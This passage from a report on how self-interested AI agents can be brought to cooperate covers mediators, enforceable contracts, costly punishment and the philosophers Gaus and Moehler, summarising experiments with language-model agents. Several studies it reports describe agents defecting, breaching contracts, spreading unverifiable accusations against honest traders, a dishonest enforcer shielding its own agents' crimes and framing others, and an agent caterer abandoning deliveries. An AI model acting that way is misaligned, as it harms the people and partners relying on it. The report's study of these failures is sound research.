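The rule for a lone delegator is essential because if the mediator cooperated in that case too, delegating would be just another way to cooperate, and defection would dominate it. The same problem arises in larger groups. Suppose three players each have 1 unit, which they can keep or put into a pool that grows by half and is then shared equally. If all contribute, each gets 1.5, and if none do, each keeps 1. If only two delegate, a mediator designed to maximize the group's total would still contribute for them. The third player would get 2 by staying out,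 and so would never delegate. If the mediator instead contributes only when all three delegate, a player who stays out gets 1, so joining is better.

In *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023) trained mediators and agents together by trial and error. When they trained the mediator only to maximize total welfare, agents sometimes refused to delegate, either because the mediator's objective conflicted with theirs or because they could exploit the agents that had delegated. Adding the agents' incentives as a constraint on the mediator's training dealt with this. The mediator could also achieve more when each act of delegation lasted for several moves. Monderer and Tennenholtz had already proved that in symmetric games, where all players are in the same position, some mediator can achieve the highest total welfare with everyone delegating in equilibrium.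 Their proof doesn't extend to games in which some players are better placed than others.

### Changing the payoffs by contract

An enforceable contract is an agreement whose payments or penalties take effect whatever the parties later want. Suppose Bill and Rose sign a contract that requires a lone defector to pay the cooperator t. If Rose cooperates, Bill gets 2 by cooperating and 3 − t by defecting. If she defects, he gets t by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperation is better for him in both cases if t is more than 1. With t at 1.5, for example, cooperating gets him 2 instead of 1.5 if Rose cooperates, and 1.5 instead of 1 if she defects.

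| Payoffs (Bill, Rose) | Rose cooperates | Rose defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **Bill defects** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use this example in *Get It in Writing*, with 3 subtracted from every payoff. Both players have a reason to sign, because each can expect 2 with the contract and 1 without it. Bill then keeps the agreement even if he chooses case by case, since breaking it would leave him 0.5 worse off. The contract still works when the temptation is greater, if the parties set the payment high enough. If the reward for defecting alone rises from 3 to 10, t has to exceed 8.

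The parties must commit to the payment before they act. Christoffersen and colleagues contrast contracts with gifts, which agents can give one another freely at any time. Gifts cannot change a game's equilibria, because an agent that has already received what it wanted has no reason to pay for it.

Contracts can also produce outcomes that no mediator could get instrumental agents to accept. In one of the paper's simulations, an ambulance is stuck behind slower cars where lanes merge. For each moment of delay, the ambulance loses 100 units of reward and each car loses 1. The cars only lose by letting the ambulance pass, so they would not use a mediator that asked them to wait. Under a contract, the ambulance can pay them to wait and still lose less than it would by staying behind them.

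Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if one agent makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer and can choose from a rich enough set of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the agents the highest possible total payoff. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, no strategy relies on a threat that the agent would not want to carry out. The proposer also keeps the entire gain from the contract. In the cap game, Rose can expect 1 without a contract, so Bill can add a signing fee of 1 for her to pay, leaving him with 3 and her with 1. The result fails if two or more agents can make proposals. It also depends on agents accepting contracts that serve them, but when a contract needs everyone's signature, an agent that expects another to refuse loses nothing by refusing too.

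Agents that learn by trial and error may not find good contracts even when they exist. In a simulated orchard, apples grow only if somebody cleans the river, which brings the cleaner no direct reward. Ordinary training with contracts worked less well in this simulation when there were four or eight agents. Agents did better when they practised under randomly chosen contracts before learning which ones to propose and accept.

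### Four mechanisms compared

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, gave the same language models the same games under repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts. They used four social dilemmas:

- The prisoner's dilemma has the same payoffs as the cap game.
- The public goods game is the three-player pool described above.
- In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller earns that price. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns their own price plus 2, and the dearer one earns the lower price minus 2. Each therefore wants to undercut the other, until both name 2.
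- In the trust game, an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns. Both get 10 if they cooperate and 4 if they defect. If the investor cooperates and the partner doesn't, the investor gets 0 and the partner 20.

The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. The researchers told each one to maximize its own total points and gave the actions neutral labels such as "A0". They ran every match-up three times, collecting more than 50,000 decisions.

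In the single encounters used as a baseline, the recent models nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned first. The only exception was GPT-4o, an older model, which cooperated about half the time in the two-player games and about a fifth of the time in the public goods game.

In the repetition and reputation conditions, the continuation probability was 0.8, more than high enough to support cooperation in all four games, and the models saw the last three rounds. One version of reputation showed a partner's recent games. A fuller version also showed the records of that partner's earlier partners, and of those partners' earlier partners. For mediation and contracts, each model proposed a mediator or contract, all the players voted, and the winning proposal was adopted. Players could still decline to delegate to the mediator, and a contract took effect only if everyone signed it.

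Tewolde and colleagues prove one theorem covering all four mechanisms, which applies to any game with an equilibrium and another outcome that every player prefers. Mediation and contracts each have a subgame-perfect equilibrium that achieves the preferred payoffs. So do repetition and the fuller version of reputation, if δ is high enough. In the proof for mediation, every player proposes the same mediator, votes only for it and delegates only to it. If another mediator wins, all players fall back on the original equilibrium. No player acting alone can gain by departing from this plan.

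Universal defection, with everyone refusing any contract, also remains an equilibrium. Like the folk theorem, the proof shows that cooperation is possible but not that agents will reach it. The proof gives no reason to expect one mechanism to work better than another, but the mechanisms' results differed greatly in the experiments. The table shows average payoffs, scaled so that 0 is the payoff if all players defect and 1 is the payoff if all cooperate.

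| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Reputation, partner's record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

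Contracts outperformed mediation almost entirely because of the public goods game, where 94 per cent of the proposed contracts made contributing a weakly dominant strategy. The proposed mediators were worse in that game than in the prisoner's dilemma, and GPT-4o and Qwen3 often failed to delegate even to a good one. In the trust game, repetition did better than either contracts or mediation.

Many proposals were faulty, but voting usually protected the group from them. The group needed only one good design, and in most settings at least one proposal won unanimous approval 70 to 90 per cent of the time.

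Reputation did much worse than in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, where agents could post public messages about one another. The models in *CoopEval* saw only lists of past moves, and longer lists made the results worse. The models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that mediators and contracts are easier to understand, because a contract states the new incentives openly and a mediator reduces the decision to whether to delegate. Reputation requires an agent to interpret other agents' histories without an agreed standard for judging them. Tewolde cautions that the experiment compared particular versions of the mechanisms, and that other versions could rank differently.

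### Why selection now favours cooperators

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated users gradually moving to the models that earned most, starting with equal shares of the six models and running for 1,000 steps. Without a mechanism, the average payoff fell from 0.07 to 0.02. It rose to 0.99 with repetition and to 1.00 with either mediation or contracts. The researchers couldn't run this simulation for reputation, where partners change every round.

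Without a mechanism, GPT-4o had the lowest average payoff, −0.13, which was worse than if every model had defected, because the other models exploited it. As GPT-4o died out, the other models' payoffs also fell because they could no longer exploit it. Under mediation, GPT-4o again had the lowest average payoff, 0.24, but the reason was that it often failed to delegate, so selection removed a model that was making cooperation harder.

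In the cap game without a mediator or contract, unconditional cooperators earn 1 less than defectors, however common they are. A mediator reverses the direction of selection. Suppose a share x of the population always delegates to the mediator and the rest always defect. A delegator earns 2 with another delegator and 1 with a defector, or 1 + x on average. A defector always earns 1, so delegators do better whenever there are other delegators to meet. The same is true of agents that sign the contract and defect whenever their partner refuses to sign.

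Repetition is less favourable to cooperators when they are rare. At δ = 0.8, two grim-trigger players can expect 10 each and two defectors 5 each. When a grim-trigger player meets a defector, the grim-trigger player gets 4 and the defector gets 7. If a share x of the population plays grim trigger and the rest defect, grim-trigger players earn an average of 4 + 6x and defectors 5 + 2x, so cooperation spreads only if more than a quarter of the population starts out playing grim trigger. Most of the six models cooperated readily enough with a repeat partner for selection to raise the average.

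The simulation selected only among six existing models, so it doesn't show what would happen if developers trained new ones specifically to beat a mechanism.

### A market where contracts did badly

Contracts did much worse in the simulated market that Ng and Shen (2026) built for *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*. Its 18 traders all ran on the model DeepSeek-V3 and were told to maximize their own utility and reminded that they owed one another nothing. Each produced one of three goods, losing 1 unit of utility for each unit it made and gaining 3 for each unit it consumed of the other two goods. A trader that made two units and swapped them for one of each of the other goods therefore had a net gain of 4. When one trader made an offer, the other could accept, refuse, or take the goods and send nothing back.

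Each run lasted 200 rounds. The researchers added programs that always cheated: four after round 50, four more after round 100 and another eight after round 150. The table gives the average utility of the honest traders.

| Mechanism | Rounds 1–50 | Rounds 51–100 | Rounds 101–150 | Rounds 151–200 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 359 | 388 | 402 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Communication alone | 318 | 310 | 298 | 283 | 1,209 |
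| Contracts | 271 | 287 | 285 | 287 | 1,130 |

Letting traders drop bad partners and find new ones ranked second, at 1,352, and a central regulator ranked third, at 1,288. A public reputation score produced 1,105. The two mechanisms that charged traders for punishing or prosecuting a cheat ranked last, at 685 and 852.

The mediator charged nothing and required one extra decision. If both sides delegated a trade to it, it carried out the exchange, so neither could cheat. Traders used it for 57.8 per cent of trades, and Ng and Shen report no cheating in the rest. Ng and Shen suggest that the option to use the mediator deterred cheats. But the traders also remembered how each partner had behaved, which would have given them a reason to be honest even without the mediator.

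To use a contract for a single trade, traders had to propose, review and sign it, then deliver. They drew up 4,817 contracts, rejected 723 and let 725 expire unanswered. Of the 3,330 that fell due, they breached 708, or 21.3 per cent. Ng and Shen think each breach made traders warier of signing again, and that honest traders gained little from the penalties because they would have delivered anyway. Traders completed only 2,717 trades under contracts, compared with 12,563 under communication alone.

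The penalty may also have been too small. It was 6 for any breach, which is what two units are worth to a consumer, so breaking a larger contract could still have been profitable. In the cap game, the payment of more than 1 works because it exceeds the gain from defecting.

The difference from *CoopEval* is smaller than it looks. *CoopEval* compared contracts with isolated encounters in which nearly everyone defected. In the market, "communication alone" already included repeated dealings, remembered partners and public warnings, so contracts had less cheating to prevent. They also took more effort to use than in *CoopEval*, where one agreed contract covered the whole game. Contracts fell furthest behind in the first 50 rounds, before the researchers added any cheats. In the last 50, when 16 of the 34 participants were programmed to cheat, contracts were slightly ahead.

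These comparisons rest on one run per mechanism. Ng and Shen later ran the market with mediation six more times, replacing the simple cheats with language-model agents given increasingly refined instructions to do harm. The totals ranged from 1,350 to 1,773, and the highest came from the first and crudest attack. Given this spread, the gap of 79 between contracts and communication alone could be due to chance. Mediation's lead of 347 over communication is more convincing, but it also needs to be replicated.

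The most damaging attackers avoided the mediator. They picked real trades from the public record and added accusations that nobody could check, such as that a partner was saving its best prices for somebody else. They also sent honest traders many tempting offers. In rounds 51 to 100, trades between honest agents fell from 1,912 to 1,367. The mediator could not prevent this because it can guarantee a trade only when two agents bring it one, and these agents did not reach that stage.

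### Contracts that agents write themselves

In the cap game, the right contract is easy to find. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos et al., 2026) tested whether language models could write their own contracts in a harder setting, a board game called CT-Bench. Two players cross a grid of red and blue squares, using up a chip of the matching colour for each step. One starts with red chips and the other with blue. Reaching the goal is worth 20 points and each leftover chip is worth 5. Each of six models played against a copy of itself on 80 boards.

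Without contracts, players could promise to pay for some of each other's steps, but they broke an average of 32 per cent of these promises. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke 1 per cent, and the smaller of two Qwen models broke 94 per cent. The researchers then let the players negotiate a contract before the first move. In one version, a judge model turned the agreement into a structured list of who would pay for which squares, which the game carried out automatically. A player that could not pay scored 0. The players' combined score rose from 0.77 to 0.89 of the maximum.

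Contracts left in ordinary language worked less well. The judge reread the whole negotiation at each turn to decide whether the agreement covered the move. On boards where each player needed two of the other's chips, both players reached the goal in 46 per cent of games with these contracts, compared with 61 per cent without a contract and 79 per cent with the structured list. Both kinds of contract covered about 1.3 squares per player, so the players still had to trade for the rest. Players with ordinary-language contracts proposed fewer than half as many further deals. When they refused a deal, they usually said the contract already gave them what they needed, which was often wrong.

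On other boards, one player could reach the goal alone and the other could not. Structured contracts raised the weaker player's average score by 68 per cent but made no significant difference to the stronger player's. An instrumental agent in the stronger position should have demanded something in return for its help. For example, the weaker player might need one red chip. Without a trade, the stronger player could score 70 and the weaker one 0. If the stronger player gave up a red chip for two blue ones, it could score 75 and the weaker player 65. The models seldom found such deals. Many of their contracts had each player cover the same number of squares.

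The contracts that helped the weaker player therefore gave the stronger one little instrumental reason to sign. The models may have tended to split things evenly, or they may have underestimated how much the stronger position was worth. Because each model played only copies of itself, the results don't show whether a shrewder partner would have taken advantage of it.

### Who supplies the enforcer?

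In all these experiments, the researchers controlled the software that carried out the mediator's decisions and collected the payments. Outside a laboratory, whoever runs that software may have their own goals.

Suppose Bill bribes the mediator to cooperate for Rose and defect for him. He gets 3 instead of 2, so he can offer a bribe of up to 1, and Rose gets nothing. If Rose thinks this will happen with probability b, she expects 2(1 − b) from delegating alongside Bill. She gets 1 by defecting, so she should delegate only if b is below 1/2.

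The mediator might stay honest to protect its business. If it earns a fee of f per trade and δ is 0.8, it can expect 4f in future fees from Bill and Rose. If they would find out about a bribe and leave, a fee above 0.25 makes honesty more profitable than taking a bribe of 1. With a hundred pairs of customers who would all leave, a fee above 0.0025 is enough. A third party can therefore also be honest for instrumental reasons, but its honesty then depends on repetition and reputation, which have the same weaknesses here as they do between Bill and Rose. Its customers must notice the cheating and have somewhere else to go.

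Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, tested what happens when an enforcer is dishonest. They simulated a town where agents running on Grok models belonged to three organizations and could steal from, attack or intimidate one another. One organization hosted the system that checked every action. No crimes occurred when the host was honest, but a dishonest host let through 71 crimes by its own agents. It also upheld none of the 42 complaints against them and all 55 of its false accusations against innocent agents.

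The other agents did not react as a mediator's customers would need to in order to keep it honest. They kept sending complaints to a system that never upheld them, and nobody proposed expelling an agent of the cheating organization, although the rules allowed it. Losing the trust of such agents would do an enforcer little harm.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues' solution is to do without a trusted host. Every action becomes a signed entry in a shared record, and each organization checks for itself whether the rules allow it. The same attempts at cheating then produced no crimes and no false convictions in ten runs. The three researchers helped to design the system they were testing, and the agents had no means of attacking the record itself, so a determined opponent might do better. A shared record is also limited to what the software can observe. It can establish that Bill's agent sent a payment,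 but not that a caterer's food was fit to eat. Christoffersen and colleagues' theorem has a similar requirement, because a contract can only penalize a departure from the agreed plan if it can identify who departed. (Circumstances that a contract cannot tell apart cause further trouble, even when the enforcer is honest.)

### What the agents' own reasoning contributes

Ivanov and colleagues argue that cooperation is meaningful only when it results from agents' self-interested decisions. Voluntary mediation and contracts both meet that standard because they don't change what the agents want, and any agent can stay out. Tewolde calls such mechanisms "morality-agnostic" for this reason. In *CoopEval*, the models' stated reasons for their choices under all four mechanisms were mostly about maximizing their own payoff and finding the best response to the other players.

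Mediators and contracts also help only agents that understand their interests well enough to use them. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating to the mediator was its best choice, but then chose partly at random to "stay unpredictable".

But much of the cooperation depends on the mechanism, since the same models defect in single encounters without it. Bill's reasoning leads him to delegate to the mediator, which then cooperates for him. Under a contract, he still chooses whether to hand over his cap, but he does so because keeping it would leave him worse off. Neither mechanism gives him a disposition to cooperate that Rose could rely on elsewhere.

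Some forms of enforcement need no cooperative reasoning. In other runs of the simulated town, a strict rule blocked every crime before it took effect. The agents attempted 341 crimes in 18 runs, so, like Kant's devils, they were clearly restrained by enforcement rather than by their own reasoning.

Blocking of this kind affects every agent in the system, whereas a mediator or a contract binds only the agents that agree to use it. An agent that can do better alone, such as the stronger player in CT-Bench, will stay out unless the others compensate it for joining or can make staying out less rewarding.

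## Who pays to punish rule-breakers

When no outside enforcer exists, agents can still make breaking an agreement less rewarding by punishing whoever breaks it. But the punisher usually loses something too. An agent without moral motivation will punish only if it expects to gain more than it loses, and it gains most when another agent does the punishing.

### The cost nobody wants to bear

Suppose Ann, Bill, Rose and Max each have 20 tokens, which they can keep or put into a pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 to every member. If all four contribute everything, each ends up with 32. If Max keeps his tokens while the others contribute, he gets 44 and they get 24 each. Free-riding therefore gains him 12 and costs each of the others 8.

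Suppose the members can see who contributed and can then pay to punish those who didn't. Each token a punisher spends takes 3 from the offender. If Max free-rides, Ann has to spend 5 tokens, which take 15 from him, to make it unprofitable.

If the four will never meet again, Ann has no instrumental reason to punish Max. He has already kept his tokens, and punishing him would only reduce her payoff from 24 to 19. Max can foresee this, so the threat doesn't deter him.

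Suppose instead that there is another round, and that punishing Max once would make him contribute to it. Ann, Bill and Rose would gain 8 each, or 24 in total, at a cost of 5. But whoever pays that cost gains only 3, while the other two gain 8, so each would rather someone else did it. Leaving others to pay for punishing rule-breakers is called second-order free-riding. If the three cannot coordinate, there is an equilibrium in which each punishes Max with 21 per cent probability, and he escapes punishment about half the time. They could agree to share the cost, but each would be tempted to break that agreement too.

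The problem gets worse as groups grow. In a group of 100 whose pot still pays out 1.6 tokens in total for each token contributed, Max's contribution is worth only 0.32 tokens a round to each of the others. If Ann spent the 7 tokens needed to deter him, she would recover them only if he then contributed for 22 rounds, although the 99 members other than Max would together gain more than 7 tokens in a single round.

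### When punishing serves the punisher

In the group of four, Ann ends up 3 ahead even if she pays the whole cost herself. *When Punishment Pays* points out that punishers in repeated games can gain more from restored cooperation than they spend. Punishing therefore requires no moral motive. One of the paper's examples from other species is the chasing of cleaner fish that eat their host's tissue instead of its parasites.

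The gains from punishment can take time to appear. In the human experiment reported in *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment*, groups that could punish earned less in the early rounds than groups that could only express disapproval. Their earnings then rose, while those of the other groups stayed level or fell. But nobody gains by punishing in a known last round, so the threat of punishment fails in that round and then in each round before it, just as cooperation does.

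Ann also has a reason to punish if the others will punish her for failing to. Suppose it is her turn to punish Max, which costs her 5 tokens, and Bill will spend 2 tokens to take 6 from her if she doesn't. She loses less by punishing Max. Rose can give Bill a reason to spend his 2 tokens by threatening to spend 1 token to take 3 from him if he doesn't. Each threat takes fewer tokens to carry out than the one before, and if everyone believes the threats, nobody has to spend any.

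Punishing members who fail to punish rule-breakers can be an equilibrium when the game has no known end, but members must know who failed to punish whom and whether they had an excuse. The same threats could enforce a harmful rule, such as one against contributing.

Reputation can give Ann another reason to punish Max. If others see her do it, they may be less willing to cheat her later. Preventing a single free ride saves her 8 tokens, more than the 5 she spends on punishing. This works only if they can identify her as the punisher. *Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations* lists indirect reciprocity, voluntary participation, and networks that limit who meets whom among the mechanisms that solve both free-rider problems at once in theoretical models.

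Groups can also collect the money for punishment in advance. *Solving the second-order free rider problem in a public goods game* (Ozono, Jin and colleagues, 2016) tested a system in which followers choose whether to support a leader, who can use the pooled money to punish any of them. The leader no longer has to pay personally, but each follower would still prefer the others to fill the fund. In *When Transparency Backfires* (2026), the leader of a group of artificial agents has a budget for fines that renews each round, so the members never have to decide whether to contribute, but outside an experiment somebody would have to supply that budget.

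### Gaus's case against instrumental rules

In *The Order of Public Reason* (2011), Gaus doubts that solutions like these could support the rules of a large society. His subject is social morality, the rules of conduct that people demand of one another in everyday life. He examines two kinds of instrumental theory. One relies on repeated dealings and reputation, and assumes that agents choose case by case. The other, which includes Gauthier's theory, drops that assumption, and Gaus thinks this changes the meaning of rationality.

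Lister (2011), reviewing *The Order of Public Reason*, explains that Gaus rejects the first kind of theory because it shows little promise of "scaling up" from small groups to large, diverse societies. The group of 100 illustrates the difficulty. In *Précis*, a summary of the book, Gaus accepts that instrumental theorists have correctly described the problem of cooperation, but denies that people could have reasoned their way out of it.

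Gaus's alternative is the rule-following punisher, who internalizes a rule and follows it as long as enough others do, even when breaking it would serve their goals better. Rule-following punishers also use their own resources to punish offenders, without calculating whether they will recover them. In this report's terms, they treat the rule as a conditional moral constraint.

Gaus, in *On social disorder*, argues that a society needs people who follow rules even when they could escape punishment, and who also punish those who break them. Cheats can easily exploit cooperators who ignore other people's violations. But punishment isn't enough, he thinks, because modern life offers many chances to cheat undetected. Officials who obeyed rules only from fear could also abuse their power whenever nobody could punish them.

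### How selection could produce punishers

If reasoning cannot turn an instrumental agent into a rule-following punisher, something else must explain how such people came to exist. Gaus, developing a proposal by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, attributes them to biological and cultural evolution. Costa (2017), in *Context Dependence in Gaus's Evolutionary Account of Public Reason*, sets out the argument in steps, which the cap game can illustrate.

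Suppose that simple rule followers always cooperate and never punish, while defectors always defect. Rule-following punishers also cooperate, but if their partner defects, they give up 1 unit of payoff to take 3 from that partner.

| Payoff to | Against simple rule follower | Against rule-following punisher | Against defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule follower | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Rule-following punisher | 2 | 2 | −1 |
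| Defector | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Defectors spread among simple rule followers, as they do among any unconditional cooperators. A defector among rule-following punishers earns 0 and dies out. In a population of only punishers and defectors, the punishers earn more if defectors make up less than half.

An agent that chooses case by case would keep its token after a partner defects, since punishing would reduce its payoff from 0 to −1. But selection favours whichever strategy earns more on average, even if that strategy sometimes requires a loss, so punishers can outlast defectors.

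Second-order free-riding is still a problem. Simple rule followers always earn at least as much as punishers, and more whenever there are defectors to punish. If 1 per cent of the population defects, punishers earn only 0.01 less per meeting. But once the defectors have gone, simple rule followers can become more common by chance, as unconditional cooperators can among Danielson's agents. When they make up more than two-thirds of the population, defectors can invade again. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* describes the same sequence, in which cooperators who don't punish displace those who do and leave the group open to free riders.

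Gaus (2011), in *Retributive Justice and Social Cooperation*, accepts that cooperators who never punish do better than cooperators who punish. He concludes that a society needs some members who punish from evolved sentiment or instinct instead of calculation. Costa notes that the non-punishers' advantage could shrink if rule followers were punished for failing to punish. Competition between groups might also explain why punishment persists, since groups with punishers may do better than groups without them, even if punishers do slightly worse than non-punishers in the same group.

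Lister finds that Gaus's model depends on favourable conditions. With the payoffs above, for example, a few punishers could not establish themselves among defectors, because each would earn close to −1 while the defectors earned close to 1. Lister still thinks the model at least shows how rule-following could develop.

Costa questions the evidence that most people are rule-following punishers. Much of it comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. People refuse offers below 20 per cent about half the time, although a purely instrumental player who cared only about the money would accept any positive amount. Costa argues that behaviour in these experiments depends heavily on conditions such as anonymity, which are unlike most of social life. He concludes that the experiments neither refute Gaus's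 account nor give it enough support.

Developers could directly build agents that follow the rules and punish rule-breakers, but competition might remove these punishers. A user who kept whichever agent scored best would prefer one that follows the rules without punishing, because punishing lowers an agent's score. A platform that chose between whole groups of agents might instead prefer a group with punishers, because that group would be better at keeping out defectors.

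### Moehler's reply

Moehler agrees with Gaus that purely instrumental agents probably could not establish and maintain social morality as people usually understand it. But he thinks Gaus looks for instrumental morality in the wrong place. Gaus's own theory applies to people who regard one another as free and equal and judge rules impartially. It gives people who reject these ideals no reason to comply.

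Moehler therefore proposes two levels of agreement. People use their shared moral rules wherever they have them. Purely instrumental rules apply only where people have no shared moral rules but still share an aim, such as lasting peaceful cooperation.

He defines these "cases of conflict" narrowly. The parties must have tried and failed to settle their dispute through their own ideals, existing conventions and a neutral third party. The dispute must also be so serious that they cannot carry on without settling it, and may come to see destructive action as the better option. They may even hate one another, but they must want to stay alive and must value lasting cooperation more than refusing to cooperate in any particular dispute.

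For these cases, Moehler derives a rule for dividing what is in dispute that restricts the parties only as much as peace requires. Each party values peace more than anything it could win by breaking the rule, so obeying is always its best choice as long as others obey too. An agent that chooses case by case could therefore follow the rule. Moehler still wants institutions to back the rule and everyone to sign an actual contract, because people may lack moral feelings that support it.

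The argument works if every breach puts peace at risk. But an agent that could break the rule secretly, or against an opponent too weak to retaliate, might gain from the breach and still keep the peace. In Moehler's model, agents choose the rule without knowing whether they will be the stronger party in future conflicts, but they may well find out when a conflict arises. The familiar problem then returns of why the stronger party should comply with an agreement that no longer serves it.

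### Do agents from different makers fit?

Artificial agents from different makers can have unrelated goals, such as increasing profits and saving water. But if both run on language models, they are unlikely to be complete moral strangers, because such models learn from much of the same human writing and many developers train them to be honest and avoid harm. If two agents share norms like these and act on them, Moehler would have them use those norms first.

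It is harder to show that the agents share a lasting interest in peace. An agent that exists only for one contract may have no stake in cooperation after the contract ends. The Claude Opus 5 caterer described earlier stopped delivering as soon as the remaining payments no longer covered its costs. An agent also has less to lose from a destructive conflict than a person does if its owner can restore it from a copy.

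The firm behind the agent may fit Moehler's description better, because it expects to stay in business and can lose customers, property and legal protection. For the theory to apply to the agent as well, the firm would have to give it these long-term interests, for instance by telling it to protect the firm's future contracts.

Most of the agents' disputes would also fall outside Moehler's definition. If two purchasing agents disagree about a late delivery, their owners can go to court or trade with someone else. Disputes between agents working for rival states that depend on the same communications network are more likely to fit the definition. These agents may recognize no common judge and share few moral ideals, but still have a strong interest in keeping the network running.

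### Language models that can punish one another

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models would pay to enforce cooperation. Seven copies of the same model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every agent first chose between a group with sanctions and one without, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to put into that group's pot. The pot was multiplied by 1.6 and split equally among the group's members.

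Members of the sanctioning group had another 20 tokens, which they could keep or spend on rewarding or punishing one another. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on punishment took 3 from the agent punished. Each agent would earn 52 tokens a round if everyone cooperated fully and 40 if everyone free-rode. The agents could not communicate, and their labels changed every round, so none could build an individual reputation. The prompts gave them no explicit goal.

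The conventional models, which answer without extended reasoning, contributed 69 to 94 per cent of their tokens, while the reasoning models contributed 27 to 63 per cent. In the table, free-riding means contributing 5 tokens or fewer.

| Model | Tokens contributed | Chose sanctioning group | Punishments per reward | Free-riding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94% | 100% | 0.06 | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 74% | 59% | 0.50 | 0% |
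| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 98% | 0.05 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 98% | 0.00 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 63% | 70% | 0.88 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 55% | 100% | 0.71 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 46% | 43% | 0.22 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 46% | 48% | 0.08 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 27% | 28% | 0.60 | 69% |

Human players in the experiment that inspired this one contributed about 92 per cent and punished 1.66 times for every reward they gave. All the models preferred rewards, and GPT-4o cooperated with almost no punishment. The conventional models' cooperation therefore rarely, if ever, depended on members paying to punish free riders.

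The reasoning models did some of the punishing themselves. The high-effort version of o3-mini punished nearly as often as it rewarded, and earned 37 tokens per agent per round, less than if nobody had contributed or punished. Without punishment, its contributions would have earned about 47.5, but every token spent on punishment destroys 4 in total. This result and the one for o1-preview come from single runs, while the others are averages of five.

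Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also had GPT-4o classify the reasons the agents gave. The models whose cooperation grew over time cited cooperation in 92 per cent of their explanations for how much they contributed. The figure was 28 per cent where cooperation declined, as it did with o1-mini. In one explanation, o1-mini wrote that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff".

In both categories, about 94 per cent of the agents' explanations for their choice of group mentioned maximizing payoffs. Moral considerations appeared in about 1 per cent of the explanations for contributions, but in 35 per cent of the cooperative models' explanations for rewards and punishments. The models may have differed less in whether they cared about their own payoffs than in whether they thought cooperation would raise them, although their stated reasons may not have caused their choices.

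The researchers varied the game for Llama and o1-mini, running each variation once. Llama contributed at least 86 per cent throughout, even when punishing cost three times as much. Raising the pot's multiplier from 1.6 to 2.5 made cooperation more valuable to the group, but o1-mini's contributions fell from 27 to 7 per cent. Neither model seems to have responded closely to the incentives.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025. Later work has not shown that paying to punish works well among language models, though it includes few direct tests. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, from June 2026, used the same punishment price in a ten-round, four-player game. Its models, all from the Qwen 2.5 family with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, were no more advanced than the ones above. The option to punish raised final-round contributions from 3 tokens to about 15 in the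 human data, but lowered them by 0.3 to 2.3 tokens among the models.

One reason may be that some models punished the wrong players. In the versions with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, players who contributed more tended to receive more punishment. The largest model mostly punished low contributors, as a rule-following punisher would, but its contributions still fell slightly. Revenge doesn't explain the pattern, because being punished in one round hardly changed how likely an agent was to punish in the next. Calling the punishment a "fee" or a "deduction" made no consistent difference.

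Costly sanctions also ranked last among the mechanisms in Ng and Shen's market.

The division between conventional and reasoning models may no longer matter much, since the newer models tested by Tewolde and colleagues defected in single encounters whether or not they reasoned first. But those models were explicitly told to maximize their own points, while Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' agents were not. In the public goods game, contracts worked far better than repetition for Tewolde and colleagues' models. Once everyone had signed a contract, no member had to decide whether punishing was worthwhile.

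## Cases no rule foresaw, and agents that care about others

Even an honest enforcer can penalize only the cheating it can recognize, and no contract can specify in advance what a caterer should do in every situation. Economists call a contract incomplete if its terms do not distinguish between all the circumstances that matter. An instrumental agent will use the gaps in such a contract for its own goals, but an agent that cared about its partner might not.

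### Why agreements have gaps

*Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) collects several explanations from economics for why contracts are incomplete. Sometimes both parties know a fact but cannot prove it to an outsider. For example, a customer may be unable to prove that a caterer's fish was stale after the guests have eaten it. An event may be too unlikely to justify the cost of writing a clause about it, or the clause may cost too much to enforce. Some situations are too complicated to describe in any text of finite length. Parties may also leave a term vague on purpose to keep some freedom for later.

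Artificial agents could write longer contracts than people do, because drafting takes them little effort, but longer contracts don't help with facts that nobody can prove. Current models also write worse contracts when the future is unclear, as they did in ContractSim.

### A repair that only the repairer can judge

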